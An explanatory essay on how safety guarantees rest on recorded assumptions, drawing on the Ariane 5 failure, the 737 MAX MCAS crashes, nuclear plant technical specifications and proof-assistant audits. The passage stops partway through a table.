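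The engineers knew that a conversion could fail. They had examined every operation in the software that could cause this kind of error and found seven variables at risk. They wanted to use no more than 80% of the unit's computing capacity, so they protected four and left three unprotected, including horizontal bias. They reasoned that these three were either physically limited or far below the value at which a conversion would fail. This was true of horizontal bias on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 accelerates harder at first and follows a different path, so its horizontal velocity builds up five times as fast.

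The calculation had no purpose by then, because the alignment software treats the rocket's movement as sensor error. Engineers of the earlier Ariane rockets had kept it running for 50 seconds after the unit switched to flight mode, so that a countdown stopped in the last few seconds could restart without a normal realignment, which takes 45 minutes or more and could use up a short launch window. Launch teams needed this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 has a different countdown and doesn't need the feature, but its engineers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change working software. The alignment software was due to stop about ten seconds after the failure.

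The backup unit was meant to handle random hardware faults, such as a broken chip, which are unlikely to occur in two units at once. A software error affects both units, because they run the same program on nearly the same data. The Inquiry Board found that people in the Ariane programme generally considered software correct until shown to be faulty, so they had not planned for an error that both units shared.

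Tests could have revealed the problem, but none used the unit with Ariane 5's trajectory. The project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the supplier had no requirement to test against it. The project had planned to include the real unit in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 it decided to use a software model instead, partly because the test equipment could not produce accurate enough signals and partly because the project considered the unit already qualified. The Inquiry Board accepted these arguments as technically valid, but saw a definite risk in assuming that separate tests or earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the unit. After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

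### Would a contract have saved the rocket?

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, called the loss a reuse error and blamed the lack of a precise specification for the reused software. Meyer had designed Eiffel, a programming language in which programmers write preconditions and postconditions directly into the code. In their view, the conversion routine should have carried this precondition:

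horizontal_bias ≤ Maximum_bias

They thought it would "probably" have prevented the loss in one of three ways. Software can check preconditions during tests and report any violation, and it can keep checking them in flight. Most importantly, reviewers would have compared the precondition with every use of the routine and immediately seen that Ariane 5 violated it.

Ken Garlington, an engineer who worked on flight-control software for military aircraft, disagreed. In *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (1997), he pointed out that the review would have helped only if several things had all gone right.

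First, somebody would have had to write the precondition. Garlington doubts that anyone would have, because the team considered an overflow of this variable improbable. But the team had already identified the variable as one of seven at risk, and had left it unprotected because of an argument about how large its value could get. To write the precondition, they would only have had to record that argument in the code, and it seems plausible that they would have done so.

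The precondition would also have had to be correct, and Garlington shows that the published one is not. It applies to an integer, but the error occurred while the software was converting a floating-point number to that integer, so the check would have come too late. It also sets no lower limit, so it accepts large negative numbers that would cause the same failure. Another version of the article, *Put it in the contract* (1997), gives the limit as 65,536 (2¹⁶) instead of 32,768 (2¹⁵), so a horizontal bias of 40,000 would satisfy it and still shut down the unit. These errors are easy to correct, but they show that a contract needs as much checking as the code.

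Finally, a reviewer would have had to compare the precondition with the new trajectory. Jézéquel and Meyer's case is weakest here. The supplier's specification did not contain the trajectory. A reviewer at the prime contractor could have looked it up, but only by questioning a decision their own company had helped to make. An explicit limit might have prompted somebody to ask for the data, though there is no sign in the project's history that anyone would have insisted on getting it.

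The other two ways are less promising. The tests never used Ariane 5's trajectory, so they would never have violated the precondition. Jézéquel and Meyer themselves expected that limited computing capacity would have ruled out checks in flight. Even with the checks switched on, a violation would have raised an exception, and the specification required the unit to shut down after any exception.

Robert Dewar (not the Dewar of Assumption-Based Planning) advocated Ada, the language of the unit's software. He thought that almost any extra care at this point would have prevented the crash, whatever the language. In a reply on the same page as Dewar's comments, Jézéquel conceded that contracts are neither sufficient nor necessary, but wrote that it is necessary to check a component's specification before reusing it in a new context. Garlington could have accepted this, since he had proposed testing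 the integrated system and giving reviewers better documents.

In a newsgroup exchange with Meyer, David Gillon objected that the Ariane project had reused the whole guidance unit rather than a software routine (Meyer and Gillon 2000). The rocket's builders installed the unit and never dealt with the conversion inside it. A limit on horizontal bias would have meant little to them unless somebody had worked out which trajectories keep it below the limit. Contract software does a similar translation when it removes internal quantities from a joint assumption. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann 1996) also treats the accident as a case in system engineering.

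The Inquiry Board wanted roughly this kind of contract. It thought the specification of every critical device should state the restrictions that follow from the device's design, and that this would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. It also recommended that the project identify all implicit assumptions in the flight software about the values it receives, and include trajectory data in specifications and tests.

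So Jézéquel and Meyer's "probably" overstates the chance that a precondition on one routine would have worked. A restriction on the whole unit would have been more likely to work, because the company that had to respect it also knew the trajectory. A realistic test would have been better still, because it would have exposed the failure even if nobody had thought about horizontal bias.

### A function that grew

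In the second case, 346 people died. Boeing developed the 737 MAX from an earlier version of the 737 and gave it larger engines. In some conditions, the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. Boeing therefore added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

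The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in the investigations of both accidents, and its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how MCAS worked in the aircraft that Boeing originally delivered. MCAS moved the stabilizer when a pilot was flying manually with the wing flaps retracted and the angle of attack exceeded a threshold. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from either one was enough to activate MCAS. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabilizer again.

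Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed and later extended it to low speeds. A tail surface has less effect at low speed, so Boeing also raised the limit on how far a single command could move the stabilizer, from about 0.6 degrees to about 2.5. An international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), studied how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) suggests that MCAS grew from a relatively benign function into a much more aggressive one without anyone addressing the possible consequences.

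The safety of the larger movement depended on the pilots. FAA guidance tells test pilots to allow about one second to recognize a malfunction and three more to react. According to JATR, manufacturers seem to treat these four seconds as the time that any pilot will need. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move

4 × 0.27 ≈ 1.1 degrees

and Boeing assumed that a pilot could easily correct this.

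At that rate, the original limit of 0.6 degrees takes just over two seconds to reach, so a single command would have ended before the pilot was expected to respond. The later limit takes more than nine seconds, so a pilot who responds on time stops the movement less than halfway through, while a slow pilot lets it finish. This comparison is rough, because one degree has a greater effect at high speed, but it shows how safety can come to depend on an old assumption about pilots when engineers change a different number.

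The same assumption affected the choice of sensors. Manufacturers classify each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and more severe classes require more reliable equipment. Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS command in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would recognize it easily and act immediately, without exceptional skill. Indonesia's final report on the first accident, published in October 2019, found that these incorrect assumptions about the crew had made reliance on a single sensor seem acceptable. The sensor's design documents alone would not have shown that this choice depended on how fast pilots react.

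### Three crews with the same failure

On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. Investigators later found that the sensor had been miscalibrated during an earlier repair. As the aircraft took off, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of a possible stall, and the instruments on the two sides showed different speeds and altitudes. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew corrected it, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. This happened more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The crew did not fully correct the last few commands, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

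A different crew had flown the same aircraft on its previous flight, with the same fault. After several commands, they noticed the stabilizer moving by itself, and the captain used two switches to disconnect its motor. When he reconnected it, the problem came back, so he disconnected it again for the rest of the flight and landed safely. This flight shows that pilots could handle the failure, but not that they would handle it at once, as Boeing had assumed.

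In November 2018, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that described the effects of a false sensor reading and told pilots to turn the motor off and leave it off. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines flight jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, about 59 degrees more than the right one. The crew discussed the two switches after the second MCAS command and apparently used them. But the stabilizer was still pushing the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the control column to hold their altitude. About half a minute before the impact, the flight data indicate that the motor was on again. The pilots made two short corrections, and five seconds later MCAS issued another command. All 157 people on board died. (The Ethiopian investigators and the NTSB later disagreed about why the sensor had failed and how much the crew's actions contributed.)

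The NTSB concluded that the three crews had responded in different ways, none of which matched Boeing's assumptions. The sensor failure made MCAS push the nose down, so the pilots had to act quickly, but it also set off several other warnings that made it harder for them to see what they had to do. The assumption that pilots would respond promptly was therefore least likely to be true when the aircraft's safety depended on it.

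### Why the assessment missed it

Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would have done. The test did not simulate a failed sensor, so the control column did not shake and the pilots saw no warnings about speed or altitude. When Boeing revised MCAS for low speeds in March 2016, pilots evaluated the hazard in a simulator again, and Boeing kept its classification as "major".

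So Boeing reconsidered the hazard without accounting for the warnings that would come with it. JATR adds that Boeing did not update some of the certification documents when MCAS changed. It also says that Boeing reused assumptions from earlier aircraft about how pilots respond to a false angle-of-attack reading, without formally validating them.

The four-second assumption also had little evidence to support it. JATR found no studies supporting the FAA's figures, and the three-second reaction time goes back at least to the 1960s, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. In several FAA studies, private pilots took many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognize and respond to a malfunction. A NASA study found that airline pilots also took substantially longer than the guidance allows, even when they expected the event. Test pilots' reaction times are a poor guide because test pilots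 know which failure is coming and what to do.

In a Boeing simulator in 2012, one of the company's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS command and described the result as catastrophic, according to the House Transportation Committee. The committee criticized Boeing for not reporting this to the FAA.

The FAA was poorly placed to find the problem itself. Boeing sent it a summary of the hazard assessment but kept the details, including important assumptions, in internal documents. The description of MCAS was spread over several documents. The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people, supervised by an FAA office of 45. The FAA at first reviewed the MCAS safety documents itself but later delegated those too. Boeing removed the description of MCAS from the draft of the pilots' manual, so the FAA board that decided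 on training was not fully aware of the function. Airline pilots had never heard of MCAS, so they were unlikely to recognize a malfunction in it.

### What US rules now require

The NTSB made seven recommendations in September 2019. It asked the FAA to require manufacturers of the 737 MAX and other airliners to consider every warning that could accompany a failure whenever they assume that pilots will respond promptly. It also asked for validated methods of testing such assumptions. The FAA and the industry had already called the existing methods unsatisfactory in a 2002 joint study.

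In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Airliner manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change the aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail, and report later changes. The Act also directs the FAA to require a new safety assessment for each significant change to an existing design. The assessment must use realistic pilot response times, and the manufacturer must give the FAA the data and assumptions behind it.

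In August 2024, the FAA revised its general rule on safety assessments, following proposals that an advisory committee had made more than twenty years earlier and JATR had urged it to adopt. The revised rule explicitly states that no single failure may lead to a catastrophic outcome. This would not necessarily have stopped the original MCAS, because Boeing had classified its failure as "major", and the ban applies only to failures recognized as catastrophic. JATR had therefore also recommended that the FAA re-examine every "major" hazard whose main protection is the pilots' response.

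The new rule will take years to reach most aircraft. Manufacturers generally have to meet the rules in force when they apply for certification, and a large programme takes around five years. Many of the designs still awaiting approval in 2025 and 2026 therefore fall under the older version, unless their manufacturers choose to meet the new one.

### What a contract check could have caught

On the 737 MAX, MCAS itself changed, and its safety assessment did not reflect all the changes. The aircraft's angle-of-attack sensors, like the guidance unit of Ariane 5, stayed the same while the system around them changed. On the previous 737, a false sensor reading mainly caused warnings and wrong displays. On the MAX, it could also make MCAS push the nose down. FAA rules required Boeing to reassess whatever it had changed and whatever those changes affected. This left out the sensors, which affected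 MCAS but were not affected by it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) recommended that the rules also cover parts that affect a change.

For Ariane 5, a contract check would only have had to compare the highest horizontal bias the unit could handle with the highest the new trajectory would produce. The difficulty was organizational, since nobody had the task of comparing them.

If the 737 MAX had been analyzed with contracts, the refinement rule would have kept the new MCAS from simply replacing the old one in the safety analysis, because a function that may move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees guarantees less than one that stops at 0.6. MCAS also assumed a correct sensor reading, which a single sensor that might be broken cannot guarantee. That leaves the assumption that the pilots will stop an unwanted command in time. Listing everything that reaches the pilots when a sensor fails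 would then have shown that the simulator tests had left out most of the warnings.

A contract can state how quickly pilots must respond, but calculation can't show whether they will. Testing this requires putting ordinary airline pilots in a simulator, without telling them what will fail, and giving them all the warnings a real failure would cause. Boeing tested pilots without those warnings, and the Ariane tests ran the guidance unit without Ariane 5's trajectory, so both assumed the condition they needed to test.

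Designers can also reduce how much they need to know about people. In its review of the aircraft's return to service, the FAA (2022) treats the single sensor, the repeated commands and the size of the stabilizer's movement as separate safety issues. The redesigned MCAS compares readings from both sensors and does nothing if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it cannot move the stabilizer further than the pilots can offset by pulling on the control column. The aircraft still depends on its pilots, but they no longer have only about four seconds to find the cause when one sensor fails.

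## Enforcing assumptions during operation: nuclear technical specifications

The redesigned MCAS is safer partly because it relies less on an assumption about pilots. When engineers must rely on an assumption, they can make someone responsible for keeping it true. The licences of American nuclear power plants assign this responsibility in more detail than almost any other regulation.

Before a reactor may run, its owner has to submit a *safety analysis*, which calculates what would happen in accidents such as a broken pipe. The analysis assumes certain starting conditions and assumes that certain equipment will work. The licence includes *technical specifications*, which require the company running the plant to maintain those conditions and that equipment. In an example from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which issues the licences, the safety analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure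 of 1,325 pounds per square inch (psi), so NRC staff impose a limit of 1,325 psi.

### What the specifications contain

The eCFR's *Technical specifications* reproduces 10 CFR 50.36, the rule that governs the specifications. The rule defines the first four terms below, and the specifications add the fifth. The examples are typical of reactors designed by Westinghouse.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
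|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | a bound on a quantity such as pressure, needed to protect a barrier that holds back radioactivity | coolant pressure stays at or below 2,735 psi |
| Limiting safety system setting | the value at which automatic protection acts, chosen so that it acts before the quantity reaches the safety limit | the reactor shuts down automatically at about 2,385 psi |
| Limiting condition for operation | the lowest performance of equipment that safe operation requires | all four emergency water tanks are ready |
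| Surveillance requirement | a test, calibration or inspection that shows whether the limits and conditions are met | staff check the water level every 12 hours |
| Completion time | how long the company has to carry out a required action, such as a repair | 24 hours to repair one tank |

If the pressure exceeds a safety limit, the company must shut the reactor down and may not restart it until the NRC agrees. If a limiting condition is not met, the company must shut down or take whatever remedial action the specifications permit.

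A plant has far more equipment than anyone could usefully regulate this way. Under the rule, an item needs a limiting condition if it meets at least one of four criteria:

1. It is an instrument that detects, and shows in the control room, serious deterioration of the pipes and vessels that contain the reactor's coolant.
2. It is a quantity, design feature or operating restriction that the accident analysis takes as a starting condition.
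3. It is equipment that the accident analysis mainly relies on to limit the damage.
4. Operating experience or a probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely various accidents are, has shown that it matters for public safety.

The second and third criteria select the load-bearing assumptions of the accident analysis. The fourth can add equipment whose importance that analysis missed.

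The criteria also allow companies to move less important limits from the specifications to the safety analysis report, where they are easier to change. In 1994 a citizen complained that companies could then change these limits without a licence amendment or a chance for the public to intervene. The NRC (1994) replied by citing its 1993 policy statement, which defines what the specifications must control.

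### One requirement from end to end

The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* for Westinghouse plants are a model that each plant adapts by filling in its own values. One requirement concerns the *accumulators*, tanks of water under pressurized nitrogen. If a large pipe breaks and the coolant pressure drops, the nitrogen pushes the water into the reactor without any pump or electrical signal. The water contains boron, which helps to keep the nuclear chain reaction from restarting. For a plant with four accumulators, the requirement works like this:

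1. **Assumption.** The analysis of a large pipe break assumes that one accumulator's water escapes through the break and that the other three deliver theirs to the reactor.
2. **Limit.** All four accumulators must therefore be ready whenever the reactor is running, with their valves open and their volume, pressure and boron concentration within set ranges.
3. **Test.** Staff check the valves, volume and pressure every 12 hours and the boron every 31 days, unless the plant has an approved programme for setting its own intervals.
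4. **Repair.** If one accumulator is out of action, the company has 24 hours to restore it, or 72 hours if only the boron concentration is wrong.
5. **Shutdown.** If the company misses that deadline, it must stop the chain reaction within 6 hours and reduce the coolant pressure to 1,000 psi within 12. At that pressure, a broken pipe loses water slowly enough for the emergency pumps to cool the reactor without the accumulators.

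The last step works like the layered contract described earlier, because it moves the reactor to a state in which a weaker assumption is enough.

Step 4 allows the company to run the reactor for a day while an assumption that the safety analysis depends on is false. With three accumulators left, one of which may lose its water, the analysis no longer shows that the reactor would survive a large break. The justification is that a large break on that day is very unlikely. If large breaks happened once in 100,000 reactor-years, for example, the chance of one in a given 24 hours would be about 1 in 36 million. The completion time used to be one hour. NRC's *Changes Related to LCO 3.5.1, Accumulators* (2014) records that the agency approved the increase in February 2002, based on a Westinghouse report.

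The time limit for repair starts when somebody discovers the problem. If a valve closes just after a check and no alarm reveals it, almost 12 hours can pass before the next check. The rules then allow 24 hours for repair and 12 for the shutdown, so the plant could legally run for about 48 hours without the protection its analysis assumes.

Completion times also indicate how important each item is. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5* notes that all three of a plant's atmospheric dump valves, which release steam when the pressure gets too high, can be unavailable for 24 hours. If two accumulators fail, there is no repair time, and a general rule for unforeseen situations applies. One plant's version of that rule, in NRC's *Limiting Conditions for Operation*, requires hot shutdown immediately and cold shutdown within the next 36 hours.

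The limit requires more working equipment than an accident would normally need. In a letter to reactor operators, the NRC explained that the standard specifications require every redundant component of a safety system to work, so that the system can still do its job if one of them fails during the accident. Under the same rule, the two-sensor cart from the discussion of minimal sets could not start a shift with only one working sensor, even though either sensor is enough for it to stop for people.

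### The reasons behind the limits

A shift supervisor who reads "all four accumulators" learns what to do but not why. Section 50.36 therefore requires a licence application to include a summary of the reasons, called the *bases*. The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* has one volume of requirements and one of bases for each type of plant. The current edition of the bases for Westinghouse plants is from 2021.

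For the accumulators, the bases describe the accident analysis, including the water lost through the break, and explain the test intervals and repair times. The Ariane project lacked this kind of information when it moved a guidance unit to a new rocket. If a nuclear company buys a different kind of fuel, its engineers can look up which limits were calculated for the old fuel.

Under the rule, the bases are not part of the specifications, so the company can correct an explanation without a licence amendment. The limit remains binding even if its explanation is wrong.

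### Changes without prior approval

Plants replace equipment and rewrite procedures all the time, and the NRC could not review every change in advance. Another rule, 10 CFR 50.59, determines which changes need its approval. According to the eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, a company must apply for a licence amendment if the change affects the technical specifications, or if it meets any of eight criteria. These fall into four groups:

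- more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident already analyzed, in the likelihood of a malfunction, or in the consequences of either (four criteria);
- the possibility of a new type of accident, or of a malfunction with a new kind of result (two criteria);
- a change to, or a violation of, a design limit for a barrier such as the metal tubes around the fuel;
- a departure from the calculation methods described in the safety analysis report.

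The rule covers both equipment and procedures, and explicitly includes the operator actions and response times assumed in the analysis. A similar rule would have required Boeing to ask whether the larger MCAS movement increased the consequences of a false sensor reading.

The test resembles the refinement rule for contracts, under which a replacement component may not assume more or guarantee less. Section 50.59 is more lenient because it allows minimal increases. The company also compares each change with a safety report that already includes earlier changes, so several small increases could each pass even though the NRC might have rejected them as a single change. The company must keep a written evaluation of every change it makes on its own authority and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months.

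### Limits that fail to protect the plant

A company can obey every technical specification and still violate the safety analysis if a limit was derived incorrectly. The NRC's Administrative Letter 98-10, *Dispositioning of Technical Specifications That Are Insufficient to Assure Plant Safety* (1998), describes two such cases.

In the first case, a company reviewed its cooling-water system and found that the minimum water level in its specifications might be too low to supply all the emergency equipment in every accident. The company told its operators to keep the level higher and drafted a licence amendment, but postponed it while preparing for a planned shutdown. It never reported the problem, and the NRC found out only after about a year. In the second case, a new fuel design and earlier changes in how the plant used a protective device meant that a power limit might no longer prevent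 fuel damage if somebody withdrew a control rod by mistake. The company again issued internal instructions and did nothing more until the NRC asked.

Both companies had made their plants safer, but the delay was still a risk because an internal instruction is easier to change than a licence. A later manager who saw that the plant had plenty of water above the legal minimum could have relaxed the instruction. The NRC accepts such instructions only as a short-term measure and expects the company to amend its licence promptly.

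A limit may also require the wrong action in an accident nobody foresaw. US rules therefore allow a plant to depart from its specifications in an emergency if this is immediately necessary to protect the public. NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* explains that a licensed senior operator, or someone higher in the chain of command if available, may make this decision.

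### What a test cannot reach

Surveillance works well for a valve position or a water level, but some tests poorly measure the property the analysis needs. For example, plants use charcoal filters to remove radioactive iodine from the air after an accident, and they test samples of the charcoal in a laboratory. In one of its *Generic letters*, the NRC asked plants to adopt a newer test method or propose an alternative, because the newer method accurately tracks how the charcoal degrades over time. A plant using a less accurate method could have passed every test with filters worse than its analysis assumed.

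Other assumptions cannot be tested in normal operation. Staff can test the emergency cooling pumps with clean water, but not under the conditions that a large pipe break would create. In 1992, a safety valve opened unexpectedly at the Barsebäck plant in Sweden, and the escaping steam tore insulation off nearby pipes. Within about an hour, the debris had partly clogged the strainers that protect the emergency pumps, much sooner than engineers had expected. Every pump could have passed its surveillance test the day before. Many American plants later installed much larger strainers after research and calculations showed that theirs might clog too.

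The same is true of assumptions about rare natural events. The owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had prepared for a tsunami about 6 m high, and the one in 2011 was more than twice as high. Inspecting the plant could not have shown that the 6 m figure was too low, though reviewing the historical and geological evidence might have.

### Repair times that depend on risk

A fixed completion time is the same whatever else is out of order. It may force a shutdown over a minor fault or allow too much time when several faults combine. In 2007, the NRC approved the South Texas Project as the first plant to calculate certain completion times from its risk assessment instead, and it has since allowed some other plants to do the same.

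Let f₀ be the estimated frequency of damage to the reactor core in the plant's normal state, and f₁ the frequency with its present faults. The main limit on the repair time t is

(f₁ − f₀) × t ≤ 10⁻⁵

so the faults may add at most 1 in 100,000 to the probability of core damage. A stricter limit applies to a large early release of radioactivity, and no repair may take more than 30 days.

Suppose a broken pump adds one in a million to the probability of core damage each day, and the limit on the total addition is ten in a million. The company then has ten days to repair the pump. If a second component fails after four days and doubles the daily addition, the remaining six in a million will last only three more days, so the deadline moves from day ten to day seven. Separate fixed completion times for the two components would not have accounted for their combined risk.

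Supporters also point out that shutting down has its own risks, because it changes temperatures and pressures throughout the plant and requires many operator actions. Taking an extra two days to make a careful repair may be safer than rushing the repair or shutting down.

The main objection is that f₁ and f₀ come from a model with its own assumptions. *Strategy Needed to Develop A Risk-Informed Safety Approach*, a report by Congress's audit office, called risk assessments "statements of uncertainty" about events that rarely occur. If the model leaves out a way for the plant to fail, such as clogged strainers, every completion time calculated from it may be too long. An inspector can check a 24-hour limit with a clock but must understand the model to check a calculated limit. The plant also goes for up to 30 days without some of the redundancy that the specifications were written to preserve.

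This objection also applies to fixed times, since they too depend on somebody's judgement of the risk. The accumulators' 24 hours, for example, came from a risk study. A calculated time with a fixed maximum seems a reasonable compromise for faults that the model represents well, but it is harder to defend for faults whose effects the model barely covers.

### The rule changes of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. The most relevant proposal is the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, issued in July 2026. Its list of major provisions includes two changes to section 50.59 but none to section 50.36.

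The first would let companies use numerical risk results to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase in the frequency of accidents or the likelihood of malfunctions. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* explains that they would also have to consider safety margins and the plant's multiple layers of protection. The second would let companies change some of the calculation methods behind the safety analysis without asking first, if they have an approved programme for checking their models. The NRC argues that the present rule can require a licence amendment merely because a company wants to use a better method.

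The complaint is fair, but the second change is riskier than the first. The limits in the specifications come from these calculations, and a new method can introduce new implicit assumptions. The NRC would review the company's procedure for checking models instead of each model, so it might never see a particular assumption. The change is not yet law. When the NRC issued the proposal, its chairman, Ho Nieh, told POWER that the commission aimed to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

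Other revisions affect how the NRC learns about problems and who reviews amendments:

- A second proposal, described by Hale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, would reduce routine reporting and record-keeping and update the rules for reporting events that are not emergencies. The details matter, because in the cooling-water case the NRC knew nothing for a year when the company failed to report.
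- A final rule of November 2026 puts disputes over some licence amendments on a faster track. According to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), this includes amendments that adopt generic changes to the specifications that the NRC has already approved.
- Another November rule drops the provision for referring licence amendments to the NRC's independent committee of safety experts, though the NRC can still ask for the committee's advice. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that it takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections.

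In March 2026, the NRC also approved Part 53, a new optional set of rules for reactors. Campbell (2026) notes in *Navigating Nuclear* that risk assessment is central to Part 53, whereas the older rules mostly use it as a supplement. A company licensed under Part 53 still needs approval for any programme change that would alter its technical specifications (eCFR, *Evaluating changes to programs included in licensing-basis information*).

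Taken together, these revisions leave the operating limits in place but reduce outside review of the reasoning that produces them.

### Leveson's leading indicators

Technical specifications mostly cover physical quantities and equipment. In 2015, Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, proposed monitoring all the assumptions of a hazard analysis in a similar way, including those about people and organizations. In "A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators", she defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that an assumption is broken, dangerously weak or becoming less valid. She builds on RAND's signposts but derives the assumptions from a hazard analysis instead of a plan.

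The analysts first work out how the system could cause harm and which constraints prevent it. They then write down the assumptions each constraint depends on, how and when somebody will check them, and what to do if one fails. The checks continue as long as the system is in use, because procedures, staff and surroundings change.

One of Leveson's examples is TCAS, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision with another aircraft. Its designers required it to work with up to 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile, or 24 aircraft within 5 nautical miles. They recorded the assumption that traffic might reach this density by 1990 and would not exceed it for the next 20 years. Engineers can see from this record that they should monitor traffic density and reconsider the limit around 2010, which they could not learn from the figure of 0.3 alone.

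Leveson's approach treats probability differently from risk-informed completion times. She thinks people estimate the probability of rare events badly and tend to dismiss those they consider unlikely, so she asks whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's life. If it could, somebody has to monitor it. Her approach avoids false precision but does not determine how long a system may keep running after an assumption fails. It also has no legal force unless a regulator adopts it, so an organization under pressure could record a warning and keep operating.

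### What enforcement needs

The accumulator requirement can be enforced because its assumptions are measurable. Two technicians reading the same water level will get the same answer. The assumption that pilots respond within four seconds is also measurable, but only through realistic trials, which an airline could not repeat every 12 hours. An assumption such as "the analysis includes every important accident" cannot be measured.

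The company also needs a safe state to put the system in when an assumption fails. A reactor can be shut down, but it still produces about 6% of its full heat immediately afterwards and needs cooling for a long time, so the specifications also contain requirements for reactors that are shut down. The warehouse cart can stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot, so its operators have to check as many assumptions as possible before take-off and rely on backups or automatic monitors for the rest.

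Finally, someone outside the company must be able to find violations and act on them. The NRC has inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, and it can fine a company or order a shutdown. A company loses a lot of money each day its reactor is off, so without this oversight it would have a strong incentive to interpret its limits generously. The inspectors also have to know the plants well enough to recognize a limit that no longer matches its analysis. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the agency is losing staff unusually fast and may have to cut nearly 200 more full-time positions. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that those who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks".

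## Auditing a list of assumptions

An NRC inspector who reads the water level in an accumulator checks whether one assumption is true. The reading is no evidence of whether the technical specifications cover every assumption in the accident analysis, or whether the analysis covers the accidents that people near the plant should worry about. An audit of a conditional guarantee has to address all three questions, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

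| Question | What can answer it | How the robot cart could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Does the list include everything the proof relies on? | software that searches the proof, and people who read the definitions | nobody in the model can walk |
| Is each assumption true of the deployed system? | measurements, tests and maintenance records | the brakes are worn |
| Does the guarantee cover what users need? | the people who rely on the system | the cart stops in time, but its load slides off onto somebody |

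### Searching the proof

Software can help check whether a list of assumptions is complete. In Lean, the command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem's proof uses, including those used by the lemmas it depends on. An ordinary proof uses at most three standard axioms of Lean's logic. Lean users mark a gap in a proof with the word `sorry`, which adds an extra entry to the list, even when the gap is in a lemma many files away. Rocq, another proof assistant, has a similar command.

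In Dafny, a programmer can write `assume` before a condition, and the verifier then accepts the condition without proof. This is convenient while a proof is unfinished but dangerous if the programmer forgets the `assume` is there. The command `dafny audit` lists these statements, along with lemmas that have no proof and promises about outside code that Dafny cannot check.

The seL4 proof has a stricter mechanism. In *Which code is verified?*, a post on the seL4 forum, Anna explains that the prover starts from the kernel's entry points and follows every call. The whole proof fails if the prover reaches a function that has neither a proof nor an explicit assumption. An auditor can therefore find most of the assumptions about C functions in two files, one for the hardware and one for the boot code. But the developers listed the entry points by hand, so the auditor should also compare that list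 with the kernel.

A second proof checker can guard against bugs in the first. Programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. A second checker can still miss an error, as happened in July 2026, when Lean's kernel and an independent checker both accepted the false Collatz disproof.

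### Premises that are not axioms

Suppose the cart's designers write their proof in Lean. Their four assumptions become hypotheses in the theorem, and they define "safe" as

stopping distance < distance to the person at detection

`#print axioms` then lists only the standard axioms, not the four assumptions, but an auditor can read those in the theorem. The premise that the person stands still is harder to find because it is part of the definition of "safe". A definition isn't an axiom in Lean, since it only names a formula.

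A hypothesis can also hide a mistake. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which a program had to translate a deliberately false statement into Lean: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45.) The program declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false statement becomes vacuously provable. A vacuity check, which tests whether the hypotheses can be satisfied, would catch this error even though a list of axioms would not.

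Axiom lists also leave out the software that the proof relies on, such as the Lean runtime, where the programmer at kirancodes.me found a buffer overflow.

### A register for the robot

To find out whether the assumptions are true, the auditor has to leave the proof and look at the warehouse. An *assumption register* is a maintained list that records the evidence for each assumption, who is responsible for it, how they check it, when the evidence expires and what happens if the assumption fails. Here are two rows for the cart, after its designers have fitted a sensor that sees 3.6 m ahead:

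| Assumption | Evidence | Owner | Check | Expiry | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
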